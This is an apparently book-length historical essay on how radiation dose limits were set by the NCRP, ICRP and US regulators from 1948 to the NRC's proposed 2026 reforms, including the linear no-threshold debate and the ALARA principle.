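### A risk "readily acceptable to the average individual"

The NCRP's most important decision in these years was to replace the term "tolerance dose" with "maximum permissible dose". It dropped the old term because it implied that exposure below the limit did no damage. Experiments on fruit flies had shown that even small amounts of radiation could cause mutations, and that a parent with no visible injury could pass them on. Most geneticists had concluded before the war that no dose was harmless, at least for heredity. The committee defined the maximum permissible dose as one not expected,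 on current knowledge, to cause appreciable injury during a person's lifetime. It held that any remaining risk should be one the average individual would readily accept.

The new definition was more honest than the old one because it openly combined an estimate of harm with a judgment about how much harm to accept. But the committee had not asked any average individuals what they would accept. According to Mazuzan and Walker, it also worried that impractically low limits would discourage the use of radioactive materials, so it chose levels that employers seemed able to meet.

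A subcommittee under Gioacchino Failla, who had helped revise the radium handbook of 1938, chose the new figure in Chicago in June 1948. The old limit of 0.1 r a day came to 0.6 r in a six-day week, and the subcommittee halved it:

0.3 r per week × 50 weeks = 15 r per year, or about 150 mSv

The new limit applied to the blood-forming organs, which the subcommittee thought were the most vulnerable. The subcommittee allowed twice as much to the skin and five times as much to the hands and feet. Workers over 45 could receive double the basic dose, since they were less likely to have more children.

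Nobody had found injuries among workers who kept within 0.1 r a day, but they had not worked under that limit long enough to prove it safe for a lifetime. Large experiments on mice and rats also suggested that the limit's margin of safety was smaller than the committee had once believed. New machines produced rays that penetrated deeper into the body. More people were also being exposed, which mattered for heredity even if each person's risk stayed the same.

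The figure spread abroad before the NCRP formally published it. Taylor and Rolf Sievert were the only surviving members of the prewar international committee, and Taylor rebuilt it on the American model as the ICRP. Failla discussed the American proposals with British experts in September 1948. A year later, American, British and Canadian experts accepted most of them at Chalk River, Canada's nuclear research center, and the ICRP adopted the essentials in London in 1950. The NCRP published its handbook in 1954, after people had been using the main recommendations for years.

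The international limit of 1950 began as an understanding among the three countries that had worked together on the bomb. Experts still set the limit, and there were few others to consult. But governments elsewhere that followed the ICRP were also adopting a limit that suited those three countries' atomic programs.

### A limit for everyone else

In 1953 the ICRP's members agreed that where large numbers of people might receive radiation, the limit should be a tenth of the limit for workers, or about 15 mSv a year, and the ICRP included this level in its 1954 recommendations. This was the first formal attempt to protect the general public, but the factor of ten did not come from an experiment, and Mazuzan and Walker call it arbitrary and tentative. The American NCRP adopted the lower limit for people under 18 but refused to extend it to the whole population, because it did not want to appear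 to have different safety standards for workers and the public.

Experts found it even harder to agree on an average dose for an entire population. At a conference in Stockholm in 1952, Walter Binks presented a British proposal of 3 r over the 30 years before a typical person finishes having children. The British thought this dose might raise the natural mutation rate by a tenth and that countries could keep to it without serious expense. Sievert preferred 5 r. Many houses in his country, Sweden, contained concrete made with radioactive shale, which would have made 3 r awkward.

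Hermann Muller, who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering that X-rays cause mutations, also proposed a dose limit for the population in those years, and later came to think it was too high. He explained that he had been afraid of antagonizing the people who used radiation. He thought that if he proposed too low a limit, they would reject his advice and go on ignoring genetic damage. He may have been right about them, but when an expert sets a limit at the level he expects people to accept, their acceptance is poor evidence that they would have followed his actual judgment.

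### Fallout

On May 19, 1953, an atomic test in Nevada spread radioactive particles over places more than a hundred miles away. The AEC told the residents of St. George, Utah, to stay indoors until the cloud had passed. Sheep farmers in the area reported unusually heavy losses, and in January 1954 the agency announced that radiation was not to blame, without mentioning that some of the scientists on its inquiry were unsure. Public reaction was mild. In March 1954, a hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific showered radioactive ash on the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat 80 to 90 miles away. The crew suffered burns, nausea and hair loss, and one man died within six months, more likely from hepatitis after a blood transfusion than from the radiation.

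Until then, few people outside the profession had heard of the NCRP or the ICRP. Newspapers, politicians and protesters now wanted to know whether fallout was dangerous, but the committees had written almost nothing for people who neither chose to work with radiation nor benefited from it.

Both sides of the fallout debate could appeal to the same science. If fallout gave each of the world's roughly 2.9 billion people a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal cancer, an official could truthfully call the risk to any individual negligible, and a critic could truthfully reply that the tests would kill about 2,900 people. That death toll depends on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is free of risk. If there were a safe threshold above the level of fallout, there would be no deaths. In 1959 an NCRP group recommended assuming proportionality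 because nobody could measure the effects of such small doses. The group acknowledged that this assumption made any permissible level essentially arbitrary, since no dose marked a sudden change from harmless to harmful.

The AEC used the committees' figures selectively. For its 1957 tests in Nevada, its guide allowed people living nearby up to 3.9 r, equal to 13 weeks at the NCRP's basic limit for workers. The ICRP's lower level for the public came to about 1.5 r a year, so the guide allowed 2.6 times as much in a single series of tests. The NCRP had made this easier by declining to set a limit for the general population.

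### The rivals

The dispute brought larger and better-known institutions into the field. In 1956 the US National Academy of Sciences published its committees' reports on the biological effects of atomic radiation. Its geneticists recommended that nobody receive more than 50 r to the reproductive organs by age 30, and that the population average stay below 10 r. Britain's Medical Research Council reported the same month.

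The United Nations had created its own Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation in 1955. Its members represented governments, including those that were testing bombs. Its first report, in 1958, estimated how much radiation people received and what it might do to them.

The most serious competitor in the United States was the Federal Radiation Council. Congressional hearings in 1957 and 1959 showed that the federal government had been relying on limits from private bodies it did not control. In 1959 the president and Congress established the council to advise on radiation and guide federal agencies. The council's *Background Material for the Development of Radiation Protection Standards* (1960) lists its members as the chairman of the AEC and five cabinet secretaries, with the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare in the chair. Unlike the NCRP, the council had a state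 mandate and direct access to the president.

### The formula of 1958

By then the private committees had cut their own limits by two-thirds. They also changed the form of the limit. In September 1958 the ICRP adopted a formula for the total dose that a worker could have accumulated by a given age:

D = 5(N − 18)

D is the dose in rem and N is the worker's age in years. The rem was a unit that adjusted for the different effects of different kinds of radiation on the body, and one rem is 10 mSv. For a worker aged 30, the calculation is:

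D = 5 × (30 − 18) = 60 rem, or 600 mSv

A person who started work at 18 under the 1950 limit of 15 rem a year could have received 180 rem by age 30. The later formula allowed an average of 5 rem (50 mSv) for each year of adult life. Workers who had received less than this in the past could exceed 5 rem in a single year, but a separate rule limited them to 3 rem in any 13 weeks, or 12 rem a year.

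For example, a 30-year-old who had never worked with radiation would start with an unused allowance of 60 rem and gain another 5 each year. At 12 rem a year, the allowance would last 60 ÷ (12 − 5), or about eight and a half years. An employer could therefore expose this worker to more than twice the average rate until age 38.

The reason for counting a lifetime's dose was largely genetic. The risk to the next generation depended on the total dose a person received before having children, not the amount in any one week. Counting this way also let employers expose workers to more radiation during busy periods and awkward repairs. The limit was slightly looser than the academy's advice, since a worker who started at 18 could receive 60 rem by age 30 rather than 50. For people living near nuclear plants, the ICRP set a limit of 0.5 rem (5 mSv) a year, again a tenth of the average for workers.

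Fear of losing their position probably made the committees lower their limits faster, but the genetic argument for doing so predated the competition. They lowered the limits just as other institutions were threatening to take over their work, and nobody had found injuries in workers who stayed within the old ones. A stricter limit was a good way for a private committee to show that it did not need replacing. But ICRP subcommittees were already discussing a reduction in April 1956, two months before the academy reported, and the NCRP had halved its limit in 1948, when it had no rivals.

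### Why the private committees kept the lead

The rival bodies drew on many of the same people. Muller and Failla served on the academy's genetics panel, and Sievert represented Sweden on the UN committee. In 1960 the staff of the Federal Radiation Council wrote that the recommendations of the NCRP, the ICRP and the academy were in "rather close agreement". This agreement made the limits look secure, but because the bodies had overlapping memberships, it was weaker evidence than the same conclusion from three separate groups would have been.

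The new bodies also left much of the work to the old ones. The UN committee estimated exposures and effects but did not recommend limits, and it asked the ICRP and its sister commission on units to study how much radiation patients received from medicine. The cabinet secretaries on the Federal Radiation Council had no time to become radiation experts. According to a Cabinet paper by the Federal Radiation Council (1960), the council consulted representatives of both private committees before issuing its first guidance. Its figures did not differ significantly from the NCRP's. The council did change the vocabulary, calling its figure a "guide" that agencies should not exceed without carefully considering their reasons for doing so.

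Replacing the committees would also have been laborious. The limit for external radiation was one number, but the NCRP had also spent four years working out safe limits for many radioactive isotopes in the body, air and water. It had published these values in 1953, and laboratories were using them. A new authority could repeat that work or adopt the existing tables, perhaps with adjustments. Adopting them was easier, whatever its members thought of Taylor and his colleagues.

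In 1962, three years after the council's creation, Congress held further hearings, published as *Radiation Standards, Including Fallout*. According to testimony there, the recommendations of the NCRP and the ICRP were still the basis of American standards and regulations. This is consistent with Haas's account, since advice that leaders had first sought under uncertainty had become routine, and it remained so even after the government had built an official alternative.

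### Sievert's plan and the Ford Foundation's money

When the ICRP faced these rivals, it had unpaid officers and almost no income. Sievert, its chairman from 1956, first asked insurance companies for money. He argued that where countries based their codes of practice on ICRP recommendations, a company could often deny responsibility for an accident. He was presenting the limits as a defense against claims, without addressing whether they prevented injuries. Swedish insurers gave a little, and Sievert turned to the large American foundations.

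He wanted a single world authority on radiation. Over several years he called it an academy, an organization, an institute and a foundation, and in 1958 he was talking of ten million dollars for it. Ernest Rock Carling, a former chairman of the ICRP, saw no hope for the commission unless it found that sum or the United Nations recognized it as the authoritative body. Sweden drafted a UN resolution on the subject that September, and American officials studied the proposal. No such authority was ever created.

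Instead, in October 1960 the Ford Foundation announced a grant of $250,000, a fortieth of the sum Sievert had mentioned. This was enough because a committee that relied on volunteers needed money mainly for travel, meetings and a secretary. The ICRP had also arranged in 1958 for Pergamon Press to publish its reports, which gave it its own public outlet.

The ICRP won recognition more easily than funding. The World Health Organization (WHO) admitted it to official relations in 1956, and the IAEA reached an agreement with it in 1959. These ties gave the commission a regular hearing in both organizations without making it answerable to either. Sievert's failure to raise ten million dollars for a world authority may even have helped the ICRP. Governments that paid such a sum would probably have asked to appoint the authority's members, and the commission had fought since 1934 to choose its own.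 It would then have resembled the UN committee, where delegates had to negotiate their text with the Cold War in mind.

The NCRP's difficulty was its legal status. The Bureau of Standards had printed its reports from the beginning but stated that it did not officially endorse them. Once the Federal Radiation Council existed, the Bureau no longer had an obvious reason to sponsor a private committee on the same subject. Several institutions offered to take the committee over, but Taylor and his colleagues chose to incorporate it independently. Congress chartered it in 1964 as the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements.

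The charter made the NCRP a lasting legal body and tasked it with developing and spreading information and recommendations in the public interest. It did not give the NCRP power to set binding limits, require any agency to follow its advice, or promise it public money. The organization stayed nongovernmental, as the National Academies' *Radiation in Medicine* (1996) notes. But a reader who saw that Congress had chartered the NCRP could easily have assumed it had more authority.

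### From advice to law

The NCRP's limits entered American law most directly through the AEC. The agency's contracts bound the companies that ran its plants to standards taken from the NCRP. From 1957 it also had general regulations for private users of nuclear materials, who needed its license. These too followed the NCRP's figures, and in 1960 the agency amended them to include the new formula. About 10,500 licenses were in force at the end of 1961, according to the testimony in *Radiation Standards, Including Fallout*. The law compelled license holders to follow these regulations, so the deference came from the AEC, which had its own experts and could have set different limits.

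The AEC did not extend this deference to the uranium mines. Miners breathed radon, and from about 1950 the Public Health Service found levels underground far above the limit that Curtiss's committee had set for dial-painting plants in 1941. The AEC bought the ore but maintained that it had no authority over safety in the mines. Many miners, among them a large number of Navajo men, later died of lung cancer. The published limit did little to protect them because the agency with the most influence over their employers did not accept responsibility for their safety.

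X-ray machines and radium were also outside the AEC's jurisdiction, and states could regulate them. The National Committee on Radiation Protection explained in *Regulation of Radiation Exposure by Legislative Means* (1955) that until about 1950 it had discouraged governments from turning its advice into law, because it expected better results from education and voluntary compliance. By 1955 some states were legislating anyway, and the committee feared 48 different sets of rules. It decided neither to recommend nor to oppose legislation, but it supplied a model state law and a set of regulations.

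Its most useful advice was to keep exposure limits out of the statute. The members pointed out that a law containing the permissible exposures of 1930 would already have needed half a dozen amendments. They proposed a short, general act, with the figures in regulations that a state agency could change, guided by an advisory board of experts and by nationally accepted codes. This was sensible because the science was changing. It also helped the NCRP's influence, because a state that adopted the model would look to the committee at every revision rather than only once, when it wrote the law.

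The committee was less impartial about enforcement. It wanted states to register radiation sources and have the right to inspect them, rather than require a license in advance. It argued mainly that the country had too few radiation experts to examine every machine, and that unenforceable rules would discredit the rest. But the American Medical Association and the American College of Radiology had joined the Public Health Service in asking for the study, and four of the nine people who wrote it represented the two medical bodies. The committee did not try to exempt doctors from control, though it urged great care to avoid interfering with medical practice.

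In 1956 a Soviet scientist on an ICRP subcommittee reported that his country was already applying the ICRP's limits. Outsiders could not check this, and workers at the Soviet plutonium plant at Mayak had received many times the permitted dose only a few years earlier. The IAEA had the authority to write its own safety standards, but it decided in 1960 to base them on the ICRP's recommendations as far as possible. It issued the first in 1962.

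Western Europe was the fastest to act on the ICRP's new recommendations. The treaty that founded Euratom, the atomic energy community of six Western European countries, required common standards to protect workers and the public. Euratom adopted its first basic standards on February 2, 1959, less than five months after the ICRP approved its recommendations, and included the ICRP's formula D = 5(N − 18). The six governments then had to put those standards into national law, regardless of their opinion of the ICRP.

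## How the radiation limits survived challenge, 1965 to today

By the mid-1960s the radiation limits of 1958 had been adopted into law in much of Western Europe and into the AEC's regulations. The ICRP's members thought the limits adequate and perhaps stricter than necessary. In 1969 a serious attack on them came from inside an AEC laboratory, based on the committees' own assumption that no dose is free of risk.

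### Gofman and Tamplin

John Gofman, a physician and chemist, had founded the biomedical division of the AEC's Livermore laboratory in California, where Arthur Tamplin worked with him. Their quarrel with the agency began over a claim by Ernest Sternglass, a physicist in Pittsburgh, that fallout from bomb tests had killed some 400,000 American infants. Tamplin reworked the figures and estimated at most about 4,000 deaths. AEC officials welcomed the rebuttal but tried to persuade him to leave out his own estimate.

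In October 1969 the two men turned to the federal guideline for the public, which allowed an average of 5 rem over 30 years, or about 0.17 rem (1.7 mSv) a year. They asked how many cancers would follow if everyone in the United States received that much, assuming that each rem raised the cancer rate by 1%:

0.17 rem × 30 years ≈ 5 rem

5 rem × 1% per rem = 5% more cancer

5% of 280 cases per 100,000 people = 14 extra cases per 100,000

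That came to 14,000 extra cases a year among roughly 100 million Americans over 30, and a smaller allowance for younger people brought the total to about 16,000. In November they told a Senate subcommittee that the limit should be cut at least tenfold. They soon doubled their estimate to 32,000.

The AEC replied that nobody would ever receive such a dose from nuclear power, since people living beside a reactor typically got a few thousandths of a rem a year. This was true, but it also supported Gofman and Tamplin's proposal, because an industry that would never need the allowance would lose little if it were lowered. Other specialists objected that the 1% figure was too high and that different cancers do not all respond to radiation in the same proportion.

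The private committees held their position. Edmund Muskie, who chaired the Senate subcommittee, asked Lauriston Taylor for the NCRP's opinion, and annoyed him by also writing directly to the ICRP. In January 1971 the NCRP issued new recommendations that left the main limits unchanged. One of its working groups drafted a defense of the population figure, but the council never officially published the draft. Taylor came to regard it as a "lucky break" that Tamplin had earlier declined to join an NCRP committee.

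The regulators went further than the committees. In June 1971 the AEC proposed that companies design reactors so that a neighbor would receive about 0.005 rem a year, a hundredth of the existing limit for an individual. Taylor testified in favor, though he worried about imposing a "lowest practicable" standard on every source of radiation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975, finalized the design objectives that year.

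In November 1972 the National Academy of Sciences published a committee's estimate that exposing everyone to 0.17 rem a year would cause between 3,000 and 15,000 cancer deaths in the United States each year, most likely about 6,000. That was well below Gofman and Tamplin's figure, but the committee still called the guideline "unnecessarily high" because society could meet its needs with much less exposure. Within weeks the NCRP's board had a proposal before it to reassess the permissible doses.

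Gofman and Tamplin lost the argument about the limit but got a larger cut for reactors than they had asked for. Most plants already met the objective, so the concession required few of them to change. It also changed the role of the committees' limits, because a reactor company could no longer satisfy its regulator simply by staying below them.

Karl Morgan was harder for the committees to dismiss. He had directed radiation protection at the Oak Ridge laboratory since the war, and he led the committees' work on radioactive substances inside the body. In 1968 he testified to Congress in favor of stricter control of medical X-rays and of radon in uranium mines. In 1973 the ICRP's members voted him off the main commission after more than 20 years and made him an emeritus member. Bo Lindell, a Swedish member who later chaired the commission, thought the vote had caused Morgan's "critical attitude",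 but Morgan had publicly criticized radiation practice for at least five years before it. After such long service there were ordinary reasons to replace him, and it is unclear how much his opinions influenced the vote. The members did not have to justify the decision to anyone outside the commission.

### A straight line to zero

Both sides relied on the linear no-threshold model, which an NCRP group had recommended in 1959. It assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, with no safe level. The main evidence for it comes from the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whose extra cancers are roughly proportional to dose down to about 100 mSv. Below that, chance and small biases increasingly hide any effect.

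The extra cancer deaths predicted at low doses are hard to detect among those that would happen anyway. The NRC's *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) uses a fatal cancer risk of 5% per sievert (1,000 mSv), against a 20% chance that an American will die of cancer anyway. If 10,000 people each received 10 mSv, the model would predict 5 extra deaths on top of 2,000, but the 2,000 would itself vary by chance by about 40 in either direction. Even if researchers knew the normal death rate perfectly, they would need about 2.5 million people exposed to that dose before the predicted excess was twice the chance variation. Smoking and diet would complicate even a study of that size.

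Scientists therefore have to choose a model for low doses using indirect evidence. One argument for the straight line is that a single track of radiation can damage DNA, and the cell's repair systems sometimes fail. But cells repair a lot of damage, especially when it arrives slowly, so a dose spread over years may do less harm than the same dose received in a second. Many risk estimates allow for this by reducing the slope at low doses, though the size of the reduction is a matter of judgment. Jack Devanney, an outspoken opponent of the model, points out that recent analyses of the bomb survivors show risk curving upward with dose, which would make small doses less dangerous than a straight line implies.

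Some of the model's critics go further and argue that low doses are beneficial, an idea known as hormesis. In 2015, three petitions asked the NRC to adopt this view and raise the public's dose limit to match that for workers. The NRC refused in 2021. According to The Hindu's *NRC backs Linear No-Threshold model for radiation safety*, the agency cited support for the linear model from the ICRP, the NCRP, the National Academy of Sciences and the IAEA. As in 1960, these bodies were too closely linked for their agreement to count as independent support.

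When the NRC adopted the model in its 1991 regulations, it called the choice a policy decision made in the absence of convincing evidence for a threshold. That is a reasonable description. The model is simple, lets an employer add up doses from different years, and probably errs on the side of caution. But it cannot be used to decide where to set a limit, as the NCRP group had conceded in 1959.

### Justify, reduce, then limit

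The ICRP responded in its 1977 recommendations by making the dose limit the last of three requirements. Anyone who wants to expose people to radiation must first show that the activity does more good than harm. They must then keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, taking economic and social factors into account, a principle known as ALARA. Finally, no individual's dose may exceed the limit, however worthwhile the activity. The ICRP had asked for doses "as low as practicable" since 1959, but it now expected most of the protection to come from the second requirement.

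The 1977 system also distinguished two kinds of harm. Skin burns and similar injuries appear only above a threshold, so a low enough limit prevents them. Cancer and inherited damage occur at random, and a lower dose only makes them less likely. To put all random harm on one scale, the ICRP introduced what became known as effective dose, which weights the dose to each organ by that organ's share of the total risk. The lungs had a weight of 0.12, so 100 mSv to the lungs alone counted as 12 mSv to the whole body.

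The new system was more logical than a separate limit for every organ, but it was not always stricter. The earlier limit for the lungs was 150 mSv a year. Under the new system, a worker exposed only in the lungs could receive about 417 mSv a year (50 ÷ 0.12).

For the whole body, the ICRP set the limit at 50 mSv a year and defended it by comparing radiation work with other jobs. In industries with a good safety record, it reasoned, accidents at work killed no more than about one worker in 10,000 each year. It put the risk of fatal cancer from radiation at about 1% per sievert. Experience suggested that where employers followed the whole system, the average worker received no more than a tenth of the limit:

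5 mSv × 1% per 1,000 mSv = 0.5 deaths per 10,000 workers a year

The average radiation worker thus faced about half the benchmark risk. A worker exposed at the limit would have faced a risk of 5 in 10,000, five times the benchmark.

The comparison made radiation work look safer than it was by leaving out the ordinary accidents that radiation workers face on top of their cancer risk. But it overstated the harm from cancer, since a cancer that appears 20 or 30 years after exposure usually takes fewer years of life than a fatal accident at 35. More fundamentally, radiation workers have not necessarily agreed to a risk just because miners or builders put up with it.

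### "Exactly" the old limit

David Sowby, the ICRP's secretary, described this approach in a letter to Lindell in October 1974, three years before publication. He said the commission was starting from risks that people accepted in other circumstances and working back to a dose limit. He wrote that the result for the whole body "exactly equals the one we have had for the past two decades".

Running the published calculation backward tests how surprising that should have been. If the accepted risk is 1 in 10,000 and the risk of fatal cancer is 1% per sievert, the acceptable average dose is 10 mSv a year. If the average is a tenth of the limit, the limit is 100 mSv, twice the one the ICRP chose. Counting inherited damage as well lowers the limit to about 60 mSv. Applying the accepted risk to the most exposed worker instead of the average one gives a limit of 10 mSv.

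The inputs in 1974 may have differed somewhat from the published ones, but the choices were the same. A method that can give anything from 10 to 100 mSv, depending on whose risk the committee chooses to compare, cannot independently confirm a limit of 50. The members knew the existing limit when they made those choices, and regulators and employers had organized their work around it. The members need not have been dishonest. The ICRP presented the comparison as a basis for the limit, but it was closer to a check, which the limit passed. Checking an old limit against a new standard is sensible, and an answer in the right region is somewhat reassuring.

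A better test would come when new evidence changed one of the inputs.

### The bomb doses recalculated

Nobody in Hiroshima or Nagasaki was wearing a dosimeter, so physicists had to reconstruct each survivor's dose from the design of the bomb, the distance, and the walls in between. The estimates in use since 1965 gave people in Hiroshima a substantial dose of neutrons, which do more damage than gamma rays. Around 1981, researchers at Livermore, Gofman and Tamplin's old laboratory, calculated that far fewer neutrons had reached people there, partly because the humid air had absorbed neutrons. A joint American and Japanese committee adopted a new set of doses in 1986.

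The number of cancers had not changed, so if less radiation had caused them, each unit of radiation had to be more dangerous. The revised dose estimates explained only part of the increase in estimated risk. Researchers had also followed the survivors for longer. Those who had been children in 1945 were reaching the age at which cancer is common, and they were still developing more of it than their neighbors. By 1990 the ICRP's risk estimate for workers had risen from 1% to 4% per sievert.

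The commission lowered its main limit for the public from 5 mSv a year to 1 in 1985, but it was slow to cut the limit for workers. At Como, Italy, in September 1987, it left that limit at 50 mSv a year, although its members had seen early results from the new analysis. The environmental group Friends of the Earth had been campaigning for a cut. Rentetzi (2025), in *A Gold Standard of Science*, recounts that *The Economist* ran a cover story that month, "Radiation Complacency", and that the ICRP chose not to respond. Two months later Britain's National Radiological Protection Board, which advised the government, told employers to keep workers' average doses to 15 mSv a year. The board's director, Roger Clarke, later chaired the ICRP.

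In 1990 the ICRP circulated a draft with lower limits and received close to 600 pages of comments. The French authorities predicted "disastrous effects both on the public and the workers". In November the commission still adopted its present limit for workers, an average of 20 mSv a year over five years. The limit for the public remained 1 mSv a year. Dan Beninson, the chairman, had justified that limit partly on the grounds that people already receive about that much from natural sources other than radon.

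If the 1977 calculation had really determined the limit, a fourfold rise in risk would have cut it from 50 mSv to 12.5. The commission had stopped relying on the comparison with safe industries. Its members judged that a worker should receive no more than about 1,000 mSv over a lifetime, and 20 mSv a year for 47 years comes to 940. They estimated that a worker who received that dose would have a 3.6% chance of eventually dying from it.

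| | 1977 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk of fatal cancer | 1% per sievert | 4% per sievert |
| Average yearly limit for workers | 50 mSv | 20 mSv |
| Yearly risk at the limit | 5 in 10,000 | 8 in 10,000 |
| Yearly risk at a tenth of the limit | 0.5 in 10,000 | 0.8 in 10,000 |

The ICRP lowered the dose limit in response to evidence, against the wishes of a government with one of the world's largest nuclear programs. But it lowered the limit by a smaller factor than the estimated risk had risen, so it accepted more risk at the new limit than it had thought it was accepting in 1977.

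### The standing criticisms

Critics have long complained that the ICRP chooses its own members, is too close to the nuclear industry, and presents value judgments as science. The first complaint is true, and Morgan's removal shows that this power can be used to drop a member. The rule dates from 1934, when it kept governments from placing their own people on the committee, and nobody has proposed an obviously better one. If governments chose the members, the French authorities might have had more influence in 1990, when all they could do was write a letter.

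The evidence on industry influence is mixed. Before the Como meeting, John Dunster, a British member, asked employers for their views, and the meeting then left the workers' limit unchanged. But he also heard from the Trades Union Congress, and the commission still cut the limit three years later. Malone, who judges the ICRP's independence partly by the absence of conflicts of interest, notes that the commission has strongly emphasized that independence.

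*ICRP workshop on the review and revision of the system of radiological protection* (Rühm, Yu et al., 2023) lists the organizations in formal relations with the ICRP, which gives some indication of whom it listens to. They include the World Nuclear Association (which represents the industry), a group for European nuclear operators, and an international network of nuclear workers' unions. Most of the rest are public agencies and professional or research bodies. The list includes no environmental campaign group or patients' organization.

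The ICRP has changed the most on value judgments. In 2018 it published an account of its ethical foundations, naming values such as prudence, justice and dignity. The account makes the judgments visible but does not explain why a committee of radiation experts should make them. A reader who knows that the commission values prudence still cannot tell why the limit is 20 mSv rather than 10.

Consultation has given some influence to outsiders, mainly those who already work in the field. In 1999 Clarke proposed a radically simpler system. Nine national societies of radiation-protection professionals criticized it, and by 2003 the commission had dropped the radical version. The public could comment on drafts of the 2007 recommendations, and Greenpeace did. The chairman of the NRC wanted a third round of comment.

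The ICRP is now revising those recommendations, and the response suggests another reason why its limits last. Rühm and colleagues report that the IAEA told the commission the current system was robust and had performed well, and asked for stability. The IAEA also warned that added complexity could slow adoption. Governments that have written a system into their laws, trained inspectors in it and bought instruments to match will be reluctant to see it change, whatever they think of the ICRP.

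### The limits in court

American judges have given the dose limits more force than the committees could. In 1974 tests found plutonium in the body of Karen Silkwood, a laboratory worker at a Kerr-McGee plutonium plant in Oklahoma, and she died in a car crash days later. Her estate sued the company, and Gofman and Morgan testified for the estate. The company argued that it had largely complied with federal rules, but the jury awarded $10 million in punitive damages. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984) the Supreme Court held that federal control of nuclear safety did not rule out such awards. Compliance with the limits was evidence of reasonable care, but a jury could still find a company liable.

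Other judges found the committees' critics less credible. In *Johnston v. United States* (1984), a Kansas case about workers who had handled aircraft instruments with radium dials, Gofman and Morgan testified again. The judge sharply criticized both men and sided with the mainstream view of radiation risk. Taylor also testified against them in cases during the 1980s.

The limits became more decisive in court after 1988, when Congress made lawsuits over nuclear incidents a matter of federal law. In *O'Conner v. Commonwealth Edison* (1994), a pipefitter blamed his cataracts on radiation at an Illinois power plant. The appeals court held that the federal dose limits defined the company's duty of care, so a worker who had received less than the limit could not win by arguing that a careful company would have kept his dose lower. A year later, another appeals court applied the same reasoning to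 more than 2,000 claims from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. It refused to make ALARA (keeping doses "as low as reasonably achievable") part of the duty, because a jury would have had no clear way to decide what was reasonable.

These rulings gave nuclear companies the protection Rolf Sievert had promised insurers in the 1950s. But the judges applied federal regulations and deferred to the regulator rather than to the ICRP. An American worker who receives 40 mSv every year gets twice the ICRP's average limit but has no claim under this reasoning, because the US limit is still 50 mSv.

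### Washington reconsiders

The United States had stopped following the ICRP on workers' doses long before the present dispute. In 1991 the NRC adopted most of the ICRP's 1977 system and the 1 mSv limit for the public, but not the new average limit of 20 mSv for workers. NRC staff later tried to bring the rules closer to the ICRP's. The commissioners rejected a proposal to prepare a lower limit for workers in 2012, and abandoned the wider revision in 2016 after most commenters doubted it was worth the cost.

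In May 2025 President Donald Trump went further and challenged the science. In an executive order, he told the NRC to reconsider the linear no-threshold model and ALARA, which the order described as lacking a "sound scientific basis", according to Zhang (2026) in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*. He also told the agency to consider "determinate" limits, fixed doses below which no further precautions would be needed. The order aimed to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050.

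That July, researchers at the Idaho National Laboratory, a government center for nuclear research, wrote a report supporting looser rules. According to Reason's *Needlessly Strict Federal Rules on Radiation Exposure Are Stalling Nuclear Power Development* (2025), they found that studies had generally not shown statistically significant harm below 100 mSv delivered slowly. They proposed yearly limits of 50 mSv for workers and 5 mSv for the public. Even if the linear model is correct, however, only enormous studies would be expected to find statistically significant harm from very small doses.

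The workers' figure would leave the legal limit unchanged, but the researchers also wanted to end the duty to reduce doses below it. Devanney called the report's limits reckless and complained that it made no recommendation about the linear model, though he might have been expected to welcome the report. He calculated that, under that model, a worker who received 50 mSv a year for 50 years would have about a 20% chance of cancer from radiation.

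The NRC published its proposal in July 2026. It kept the linear model because it found no alternative that had scientific consensus and was ready for use in regulation. It also rejected determinate limits for cancer, citing a 2020 analysis which concluded that any threshold would be no higher than 10 mSv, a fifth of what a worker may receive each year. The proposal would leave the basic limits for workers and the public unchanged.

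The NRC is preparing to drop ALARA, the requirement to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable". Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) quotes the agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, comparing it to telling drivers who already face a speed limit to go "as slow as reasonably achievable". The agency would instead require specific precautions at specific doses, such as training for workers expected to receive more than 1 mSv a year and individual monitoring above 5 mSv. Companies could reject further protection if it cost more than about $5,200 per person-rem avoided. A person-rem is one rem to one person, or a tenth of a rem to each of ten people. If shielding cost $100,000 and saved a maintenance crew 10 person-rem, it would cost $10,000 per person-rem, so the company could leave it out.

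Other changes would loosen some limits. A company could let a worker receive 100 mSv in one year if the total over five years stayed within 250 mSv, whereas the ICRP allows 100 mSv over the whole five years. The NRC would also raise its ceiling on the public's yearly dose from radioactive releases, from 0.1 to 0.25 mSv, and consider higher public limits case by case.

The NRC has a fair complaint about ALARA. Companies differ widely in how much they spend to avoid a given dose, and many spend far more than the agency's own benchmark. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist quoted by Texas Public Radio, likewise says that people understand "reasonable" differently. But in 2021 the agency defended the rule against the same objection, saying that it required only reasonable efforts. In its draft analysis, the agency now expects the changes to save the industry about $9.5 million a year.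 That is a small sum for a reform meant to help revive nuclear power, though it leaves out benefits the agency could not quantify. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, warns that companies would lose an incentive to maintain the practices that have protected workers.

The proposal is not yet law. Public comments closed on August 31, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), which tracks the NRC's rules, lists February 17, 2027, as the date for the final version. The Energy Department, which regulates its own reactors, has already made a similar change without public rulemaking.

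The US government is withdrawing its deference unevenly. The proposal to drop ALARA would also approve 13 ICRP reports for calculating doses, which companies could then use without asking permission each time. The NRC still accepts the ICRP's account of how radiation reaches the organs and how much harm to expect. It is taking back the decision about how much should be done to avoid that harm, where radiation scientists always had a weaker claim to authority. Rentetzi argues that the executive orders fall short of democratic ideals because they give too little say to the people whose health is at stake.

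Respect for the advisory bodies only partly explains why the linear model survived. Mondaq's legal analysis *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) observes that keeping the model makes the rule "more legally durable", because the agency had reviewed the question in 2021 and little new evidence had appeared since. If the NRC had abandoned the model, opponents could have sued and quoted the agency's own earlier reasoning. A president could order the agency to reconsider the science, but could not give it a rival group of experts whose conclusions would hold up in court.

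## Workplace chemical limits and the loss of confidence in their authors

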